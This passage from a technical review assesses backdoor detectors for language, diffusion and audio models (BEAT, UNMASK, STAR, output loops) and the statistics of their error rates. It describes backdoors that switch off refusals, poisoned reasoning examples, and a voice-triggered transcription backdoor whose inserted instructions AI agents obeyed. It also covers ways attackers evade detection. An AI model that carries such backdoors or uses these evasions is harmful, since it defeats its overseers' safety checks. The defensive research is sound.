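An attacker who knows the probe can train the model to refuse it even when the trigger is present, which reduced the AUROC to 42.6%. The researchers call this scenario unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. Those measures should help against an attacker who has to guess the exact request, but an attacker might also train the model to refuse any prompt that contains two requests, which would require no knowledge of the probe.

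Another attack restricted the backdoor to one class of harmful requests, and BEAT still had an AUROC of 99.7%. However, the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers defined the class as requests containing a particular word, which remains in the prompt when BEAT appends the input to the probe. A class defined by subject, such as fraud, would be a stricter test, because a probe about something else might not activate the backdoor.

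The attacker can also train the model to begin with a refusal and then comply. Against this attack, BEAT did no better than chance (47.4%) when it sampled the first ten tokens of each response, but reached 96.1% when it sampled the first 50. A longer false refusal would require even longer samples, which make the comparison noisier.

Weakening the backdoor did little to help attackers evade detection. When the researchers penalised any change that the trigger made to the model's output, the AUROC fell to 80.0% only after the attack success rate had fallen to 15%.

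### UNMASK: influence and context in diffusion models

Most language models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with an answer made only of mask symbols, predicts all the hidden words at once and reveals them over many steps. It learns this by restoring hidden words in training texts, so it can also predict a hidden word in the middle of a prompt.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use both abilities in a detector called UNMASK. They expect a trigger to strongly affect the answer but have little connection with the words around it. Neither property is enough to identify a trigger on its own, because the answer to any question depends on its main words, and an unusual word may be harmless if the answer doesn't depend on it.

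To measure the influence of the i-th prompt token, the defender masks it and compares the model's first predictions for the answer before and after. Let p_j be the original probabilities for position j of the answer and p_j^(−i) those after masking. The influence is the average of the five largest changes among 128 positions:

Infl(i) = (1/5) Σ D_KL(p_j ‖ p_j^(−i))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using the largest changes matters because a trigger may affect only a few words of the answer.

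The second factor compares two explanations for the token. If it belongs in the sentence, its probability is c, which the model estimates from the rest of the prompt. If someone inserted it without regard to context, its probability is m, which the model estimates with the whole prompt masked. When both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an insertion as

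Ind(i) = m / (m + c)

The suspicion score of the token is the product of the two factors, and the score of the input is the highest token score:

score = max Infl(i) × Ind(i)

Suppose a prompt asks for code that sorts umbrella prices, and an attacker has put a rare trigger word at the front. The figures below, for three words in the prompt, are invented.

| Word | Influence | m | c | Ind | Score |
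|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorts | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| umbrella | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| trigger | 4.0 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The word "sorts" has a strong effect but fits its context, and "umbrella" is unexpected but has little effect. Only the trigger scores high on both effect and unexpectedness. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the prompt and identify the trigger word.

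UNMASK combines a context factor, which resembles ONION's earlier search for odd words, with an influence factor, which resembles the masking used earlier with classifiers. A left-to-right model can't readily use this method, because it predicts each word only from the words before it and doesn't predict the whole answer in one step.

### Results for UNMASK

Wang and colleagues tested 40 combinations of attack and model. One attack, BadDLM, puts the trigger at the front of the prompt, and the other, ShadowMask, puts a rare word anywhere in it. The attackers' aims included inserting malicious code and switching off refusals. At an FRR of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs on average. The best of seven detectors adapted from other models detected 54.8%. That detector measures how improbable the prompt's words are in context.

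An adapted version of STRIP replaced half of the prompt's tokens and measured the entropy at the first five positions of the answer. It did no better than chance on the eight BadDLM models, with an AUROC between 25% and 55%.

For ShadowMask on one model, the product of the influence and context factors detected 99% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 5%, compared with 46% for influence alone and 66% for context alone. UNMASK detected every triggered input even when the trigger was a common word, one that occurs in 23% of ordinary coding requests. On models without a backdoor, thresholds set to reject 5% of clean prompts rejected 5.2% to 7.6%.

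Multi-word triggers are a weakness of UNMASK because it masks one token at a time. When one word is masked, the others may still activate the backdoor and may also make the masked word easier to predict, which lowers both factors. Wang and colleagues tested three phrases with each of four attack aims, for twelve cases in total. UNMASK detected every triggered input in eight cases, but only 85% in one case with a two-word phrase and 61% in one with a three-word phrase.

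Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoor with a penalty on the change that UNMASK measures. The attack success rate fell from 82% to 6%, which suggests that this attack can't easily work without the change. However, their mathematical analysis includes a case in which the trigger changes the answer but the measured influence is zero. Suppose an answer has two words, each equally likely to be A or B. The two words usually match with the trigger and usually differ without it. Masking the trigger leaves the prediction for each position at 50:50, and the difference appears only after the model has revealed one word. They did not test a backdoor of this kind.

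UNMASK requires access to the model itself, which also allows the defender to repair it. In the same 40 settings, Wang and colleagues retrained the models using the trigger words they had found, and the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

### Feeding a model its own answers

BEAT and UNMASK check each input while the model is in use. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, test a downloaded model before anyone uses it. They start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then submit each answer as the next prompt in a new conversation, for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, including any trigger.

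They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran the loop from 20 starting prompts on each. The loop exposed malicious output in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt (19.2%), across five of the models. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed it in only one combination. On the clean versions of the models, the loop caused two false alarms, so 23 of 25 alarms (92.0%) were correct.

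A low success rate per prompt can still be useful, because one success is enough to reject a model. If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 prompts would expose it about 99% of the time. But the rate varied between models. Of 20 prompts, ten succeeded on Qwen-3, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If the chance were one in 20 per prompt, 20 prompts would miss the backdoor about 36% of the time.

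The result for Llama-3.2 is weaker still. The backdoored version caused one alarm and the clean version two, both when the model happened to write about surveillance. An alarm on that model is not evidence of a backdoor unless someone reads the text that caused it.

The backdoors were also unusually strong. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and nearly 90% of those belonged to a single category of attack, so the model would be expected to drift towards malicious text. A real attacker would typically poison a much smaller share of the data. In these tests the malicious output was an explicit label for the type of attack, whereas a real defender would have to recognise harmful output without knowing what it looks like.

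### STAR: removing the prompt from a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An attacker who can alter the prompt can add worked examples that contain a false step, which the model then imitates. For example, the attacker might run a service that passes users' requests on to a commercial model. These attacks are also called backdoors, although they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

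Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, detect them by asking how probable the finished reasoning would be without the prompt. Let r_t be the t-th token of the reasoning, Q_t its probability given the prompt and the preceding reasoning, and P_t its probability given the preceding reasoning alone. The evidence from this token is

s_t = log Q_t − log P_t

A false step that follows only from the attacker's instructions should be probable with the prompt and very improbable without it. Ordinary reasoning depends on the prompt too, so a single high value is no cause for alarm. STAR therefore keeps a running total that rises only when the evidence stays high:

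g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + s_t − 2)

If four tokens have values of 1, 5, 6 and 4, the totals after each token are 0, 3, 7 and 9. The detector flags the input when the total exceeds 8.5. It ignores the first ten tokens, where P_t is unreliable because there is little preceding text.

STAR removes the prompt, which is the most drastic perturbation possible, but it compares the probability of the same text with and without the prompt instead of comparing two answers, so differences in wording don't matter. The defender needs the token probabilities, which commercial services often don't fully disclose.

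STAR had an AUROC of at least 98.9% on two models with 8 billion parameters, across three attacks and five sets of reasoning problems. Its results on larger models were mixed, although Park and colleagues say that it performs well regardless of model size. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a detector that prompts the model to check the consistency of its own reasoning had a higher AUROC than STAR in eight of 15 cases. On one task with Qwen3 32B, STAR's AUROC fell to 75.2%.

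They also tested an attacker who puts the false step at the very start, which STAR doesn't check. They conclude that evasion ruins the attack, and in many cases it did. On commonsense questions with Qwen3 8B, the AUROC fell to 45.6%, but the attack's success rate dropped by 87 percentage points. StrategyQA with Qwen3 32B contradicts their conclusion, because the AUROC fell from 100% to 81.2% while the attack succeeded slightly more often than before.

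Park and colleagues suggest that STAR would also detect backdoors planted in training, but they haven't tested this. STAR might miss backdoors that have a fixed output. Hasan and Hossain describe an earlier detector, BAIT, which relies on each word of such an output strongly predicting the next, even without the trigger. Only the first few words would then be much more probable with the prompt than without it, and STAR skips these.

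### Defences for audio language models

An audio language model takes a spoken request and answers it directly. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three such models by poisoning 5% of the safety training data. The trigger was a change in speed, emotion, accent or volume, or an added background noise, and it made the model comply with harmful requests.

The experiments covered two defences. The first, voice activity detection, removes the parts of a recording that contain no speech. The second mixes the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three models.

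| Trigger | No defence | Voice activity detection | Mixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

Voice activity detection nearly eliminated the noise trigger, which is separate from the speech, but did much less against triggers that are part of the speech itself. Mixing the weights worked better against the emotion trigger, but it badly damaged one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which then properly refused at most 22% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Volume may have failed as a trigger for the same reason it failed as a perturbation.

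Neither defence compares answers across perturbed copies. Because these backdoors switch off refusals, a defender could try BEAT with a spoken probe played before the recording. This should suit a noise trigger. With a speed trigger, however, the probe would play at normal speed and only the request would be fast, so only part of the audio would carry the trigger, as when two voices are mixed and only one has a room's echo. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

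### A speaker's own voice as the trigger

Transcription models can have backdoors that respond to added sounds, and voice activity detection helps against these for the same reason. Krčo and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Whisper that used environmental sounds as triggers, and this filter could mitigate it.

Their own attack, which is triggered by one person's natural voice, is much harder to filter. Voice activity detection keeps the trigger because the trigger is the speech itself. A defense also can't recover a clean version of the recording, because every recording of that person contains the trigger. Two minutes of real speech, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough to train the backdoor. With Parakeet, a transcription model from Nvidia, it worked on 97.0% of the target speaker's recordings and on none from the other speakers used to check for false activations.

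The transcript contains no information about who spoke, so a program that reads only the transcript can't detect the trigger either. In one test, the backdoored model added a malicious instruction to the transcript, and AI agents that received it carried out the harmful action in up to 87.5% of cases.

Comparing transcripts would catch some versions of this attack more easily than others. One version replaces everything the target says with a fixed phrase, which should stand out if it stays the same when the defender mixes in other speech. Another version reverses the meaning of the sentence, usually by adding or removing a "not". In a 15-word sentence, one extra word is a word error rate of about 7%, below the 12.5% that the unmodified Whisper-medium model averages on one standard test set. A detector that measures how similar two transcripts are, as STEP proposed for transcription, would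 hardly register the change. A test for contradiction, like the one BEAT tried, would be more suitable.

The defender also needs a perturbation that removes the trigger. Voice anonymisation is the natural choice because a sentence should have the same transcript whoever speaks it, so a transcript whose meaning reverses after anonymisation would be suspicious. But Krčo and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the backdoor still work after anonymisation, and both transcripts would then contain the same false statement. Further fine-tuning on clean speech did remove the backdoor, although this requires access to the model's weights.

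## Error rates in use: thresholds, rare attacks and computing cost

Most published results give a detector's misses at a single false rejection rate (FRR), typically 1%, 3% or 5%. Anyone who runs a detector has to choose this rate, and that can matter more than which of two detectors they use.

### How quickly misses rise as false alarms fall

Gao and colleagues published the false acceptance rate (FAR) of their text and speech detector at four settings.

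| Task and model | FAR at 5% FRR | At 3% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, LSTM, words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, 1D CNN | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, 1D CNN | 2.40% | 3.55% | 5.35% | 8.05% |
| Spoken digits, 2D CNN | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.75% | 9.25% |

At an FRR of 3%, the detector does equally well on the complaint LSTM and the first speech model. At 5%, it does better on the complaints, but at 0.5% it misses more than four times as many triggered complaints as triggered recordings.

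The curve for complaints is steeper because a few clean complaints have very low entropy scores. For example, a complaint that names the same product in every sentence may keep its label however many words the defender replaces. To reject only 0.5% of clean complaints, the defender has to set the threshold below almost all of these low scores, which reduces it from 0.69 bits to 0.34.

The low clean scores are only part of the explanation, because the threshold for the first speech model falls even further in proportion, from 0.096 bits to 0.019. About 90% of the triggered recordings score below 0.019 bits, so the detector still catches them at the lower threshold. But 36% of triggered complaints score between 0.34 and 0.69 bits, and the detector misses all of these as the threshold falls. The difference is probably because word replacement removes trigger words from some copies, whereas the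 noise trigger remains in every mixture.

### How precise the threshold is

With 2,000 clean inputs, the threshold for an FRR of 0.5% is the tenth-lowest clean score. In general, if a defender takes the k-th lowest of N clean scores, the expected FRR on new inputs of the same kind is

k / (N + 1)

and the typical error is about 1/√k of that value. For k = 10, this is almost a third. The true FRR could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.24% and 0.85% (a 95% range). Since the FAR for the complaint LSTM nearly doubles between an FRR of 1% and one of 0.5%, a different sample of 2,000 complaints could have given a figure far from 36.9%. The threshold for 3% is the 60th-lowest score and is much steadier, with a range of about 2.3% to 3.8%.

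Gao and colleagues suggest that using more clean samples would eliminate the problem of unusually low scores, because such inputs are rare. A larger sample makes the threshold more precise, but if 0.5% of all complaints score below 0.34 bits, the threshold for a 0.5% FRR will stay at 0.34 bits no matter how many the defender collects.

They also tested the threshold on the same clean inputs they had used to set it. The false rejection rate then matches the chosen value automatically, so the experiment doesn't show how many new clean inputs the detector would reject.

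Yang and colleagues set the thresholds on one group of texts and measured the FRR on another. On movie, restaurant and product reviews, STRIP and RAP came close to the intended FRR. On the Jigsaw collection of abusive messages, thresholds meant to reject 0.5% of clean texts rejected 0.8% to 0.9%, and thresholds meant to reject 5% rejected 5.5% to 6.4%. The validation set contained about 16,000 messages, probably too many for chance to explain the gap. The test messages were slightly shorter, at 64 words on average compared with 70, and may have differed in other ways. Real inputs could differ more from a defender's clean samples, so the defender should check the FRR again after deployment.

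A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target error rate by a wider margin. For UNMASK, the detector for diffusion language models, Wang and colleagues aimed for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% using 50 clean prompts. Their threshold was the third-highest suspicion score, so the expected FRR is 3/51, or 5.9%. This fits the 5.2% to 7.6% they measured on models without a backdoor. But these figures are averages, and a defender with a single set of 50 prompts could get a true FRR anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

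### Triggers that fail to work

Some triggered inputs fail to produce the target label even when unperturbed. Counting these inputs as misses can change the FAR considerably.

For the first speech model, 35 of the 106 misses at an FRR of 3% were failed triggers, and excluding them lowers the FAR from 5.30% to 3.55%. Failed triggers matter even more for the second of the two speech triggers that shared a target label. Its FAR including failures was between 6.95% and 17.65%, depending on the threshold. Gao and colleagues appear to exclude all but five of the misses, which would lower the FAR to about 0.25% at every threshold. If so, the trigger failed on more than 17% of recordings.

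Excluding triggered recordings that the model still labels correctly is fair when the aim is to prevent harm, because those recordings do none. Researchers must use the model's response to the original input to judge whether a trigger has failed. If they also excluded inputs whose trigger stopped working in the perturbed copies, they would leave out misses that they are supposed to count. They should also subtract the excluded inputs from the total. Gao and colleagues apparently didn't do this, but for the first speech model it would only raise the FAR from 3.55% to about 3.6%.

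Excluding inputs with failed triggers is less appropriate when the defender wants to find out whether a model has a backdoor. These inputs are still evidence of an attack, which a detector misses if it lets them through.

Comparisons between studies need a common rule on whether to count failed attacks. Yang and colleagues count only triggered texts that the model assigns to the protected label, and Wang and colleagues count only successful attacks when they test STEP, their speech detector, in a room. Gao and colleagues exclude failed attacks from their main speech results but include them when they compare text triggers of different lengths.

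### Why AUROC, EER and detection rates are not interchangeable

Some studies report the AUROC, others the equal error rate (EER) or the share of triggered inputs detected at an FRR of 5%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose detector A rates 90% of triggered inputs as more suspicious than any clean input, but can't distinguish the other 10% from clean ones. Detector B's scores for clean and triggered inputs follow two overlapping normal distributions of equal width.

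| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95% | 95% |
| EER | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Triggered inputs detected at 5% FRR | 90.5% | 75% |
| Triggered inputs detected at 1% FRR | 90.1% | 50% |

The AUROC gives equal weight to all false rejection rates (FRRs), including those no defender would accept. In one test in *Probe before You Talk*, the method that deletes single words had an AUROC of 89.1% but detected only 4% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 5%. In another test, back-translation had an AUROC of 87.9% but detected no triggered inputs at the same FRR.

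An EER has a different weakness because its threshold is set separately for each attack. STEP's EER was 0.31% when the triggers were natural sounds and 8.13% when the trigger was a musical effect. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which threshold to use. Neither figure shows how many recordings with the musical effect STEP would catch if it rejected only 0.31% of clean ones.

Detection at a fixed FRR is the most useful of the three measures to a defender, but it depends on a small part of the data. BEAT and UNMASK were tested on 100 triggered inputs for each setting. If a detector catches all 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Wang and colleagues also set UNMASK's 5% threshold on the same clean prompts they used for testing. When they set it on separate prompts, accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs was 94% to 97%. At 97% accuracy,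 a detector that catches every triggered input rejects 6% of clean ones.

### When attacks are rare

All these measures weight clean and triggered inputs equally, but almost every input to a deployed model is clean. Gao and colleagues make the latter point when explaining why a defender has no triggered examples to learn from.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is triggered, and that the detector has an FRR of 3% and a FAR of 3.5%, as with the complaint LSTM. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags about 300 of the 9,999 clean ones and has a 96.5% chance of catching the triggered one. That makes about 310 false alarms for each triggered input caught. If π is the share of inputs that are triggered, the number of false alarms per catch is

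FRR × (1 − π) / ((1 − FAR) × π)

If one input in 100 were triggered, there would be only about three false alarms per catch.

The next table applies the results for the complaint LSTM to a million inputs, 100 of them triggered.

| FRR | Clean inputs flagged | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 98.7 | 507 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 96.5 | 311 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80.4 | 124 |
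| 0.5% | 5,000 | 63.1 | 79 |

Raising the false rejection rate from 0.5% to 1% catches 17 more triggered complaints, with about 290 extra false alarms for each one caught. Raising it from 3% to 5% catches two more, with about 9,000 extra false alarms for each. The second increase makes sense only if a successful attack would do more harm than 9,000 unnecessary rejections.

Reducing false alarms to one for each triggered complaint caught would require an FRR of about 0.01% or less. Two thousand clean inputs are far too few to set such a threshold, because on average fewer than one of them would score below it. At that threshold, the detector would also miss considerably more than 36.9% of triggered complaints.

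A defender could instead pass flagged inputs to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, both would flag only 0.09% of clean inputs, and there would be about ten false alarms for each triggered input caught. The pair would miss 7% of triggered inputs, twice as many as one detector alone. The mistakes would probably overlap, though, since a clean text with an obvious topic may keep its label under several kinds of perturbation. A second detector that works differently, for instance by looking for odd words, should help more.

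A strict threshold may be enough if the aim is to discover that the model has a backdoor. With a FAR of 36.9%, five triggered complaints would all escape detection only 0.7% of the time, again assuming independence. As Gao and colleagues point out, a flagged input can lead the defender to the trigger and then to a repair of the model. However, someone would have to recognise the real attack among about 79 false alarms.

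### The cost of checking every input

The defender has to check all 10,000 inputs to find the triggered one, so even a little computation per check adds up. The table gives the computation for one input.

| Detector | Work per input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | N + 1 predictions | 21 predictions for N = 20 |
| RAP | 2 predictions | 2 predictions |
| ONION | 1 prediction, plus one language-model pass for the whole text and one per word | 1 prediction and 231 passes for a 230-word review |
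| STEP | 26 predictions on altered copies, plus the original one | 27 predictions |
| UNMASK | One batch of m + 2 inputs for a prompt of m tokens | 69 inputs for a 67-token prompt |
| BEAT | Ten short answer samples | 10 openings of 10 tokens each |

The computation for the first four detectors includes the ordinary prediction. BEAT and UNMASK run before the model writes its full answer, so their computation is in addition to what the answer requires. Yang and colleagues estimate that one of ONION's passes through GPT-2 takes about as much computation as a BERT prediction, so ONION needs by far the most computation of the text detectors on long reviews. RAP needs the least, and makes its second prediction only for inputs that receive the protected label.

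The delay is usually much shorter than you would expect from these counts, because a graphics processor can run many copies at once. Gao and colleagues measured the following times on a free cloud service.

| Task | Copies (N) | Model alone | With detection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, LSTM | 20 | 11.77 ms | 49.33 ms | 4.2 |
| Complaints, LSTM | 20 | 83.56 ms | 117.8 ms | 1.4 |
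| Spoken digits, 1D CNN | 10 | 1.58 ms | 2.56 ms | 1.6 |

Gao and colleagues measured these times with fewer copies than the 100 they used for the error rates. They chose the smaller numbers by finding where adding copies hardly changed the spread of clean scores. This check does not show how many triggered inputs the detector would miss at those settings. With 20 copies instead of 100, the random error in each score more than doubles, so the FAR could be higher than published.

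Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation, and a busy server has little spare capacity for the extra copies. A customer who pays a prediction service per request would pay 27 times as much with STEP, even if all the answers arrived at once.

UNMASK's check took between 0.09 and 0.95 seconds on a current high-end processor, but the relative slowdown depends on the server's workload. For coding prompts on one model, the check took 0.95 seconds and generating an answer took 5.92 seconds, so the check added 16%. When the server generated eight answers together, the time per answer fell to 1.82 seconds, and the same check added 52%. The check also takes longer on longer prompts, because they require more copies and each copy is longer. The longest average prompt in these timings had 67 tokens, so checking a document of several thousand tokens would be much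 slower.

In a speed test with an eight-billion-parameter model, BEAT was faster than word deletion and back-translation but slower than ONION, which runs only the much smaller GPT-2.

### Attack strength and detectability

Gao and colleagues maintain that stronger attacks are always easier to detect. If that were true, defenders could worry less about missed attacks, because the attacks most likely to escape would also be the least effective.

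Part of the evidence for the claim comes from how they count failures. In their test of trigger lengths, the one-word trigger succeeded on only 69.86% of complaints, and they included the other 30% when calculating the FAR. If inputs with failed triggers score like clean ones, even a detector that caught every successful trigger would have a FAR of about 29% at an FRR of 5%. A weak attack can therefore seem hard to detect under this rule, regardless of how well the detector handles successful attempts.

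Yang and colleagues leave out failures, and in their tests the pattern largely disappears. Of their 15 attacks on text, STRIP best detected the one with the lowest success rate (96.29%), with a FAR of 1.12% at an FRR of 1%. An attack that succeeded 99.91% of the time had a FAR of 87.89%. In speech tests by Wang and colleagues, natural sounds and an emotional tone of voice both succeeded as triggers on every recording, but STRIP's AUROC was 100% for the sounds and 76.56% for the emotion. In these tests, the kind of trigger affects detection much more than small differences in success rate do.

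A fairer test weakens one attack and keeps its trigger the same. *Probe before You Talk* did this by reducing the number of poisoned examples from 50, in a set of 150, to 10. The attack success rate fell steadily, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99%. On image classifiers, however, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that several detectors, including STRIP, had more trouble separating weaker triggers from clean inputs. Whether a weaker attack escapes therefore depends on the detector. BEAT needs only a change in how often the model refuses a request, whereas STRIP needs the trigger to dominate the prediction in most perturbed copies.

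Gao and colleagues also argue that attackers have little reason to use a weak backdoor, because they could instead use a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads even an untampered model. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who needs the trigger to work every time, but less so for one who can keep trying until it works once. How often the failed attempts would raise an alarm depends on the model. At an FRR of 3%, the detector passed nearly all the recordings with failed triggers as clean with the first speech model, but apparently flagged all of them with the second.
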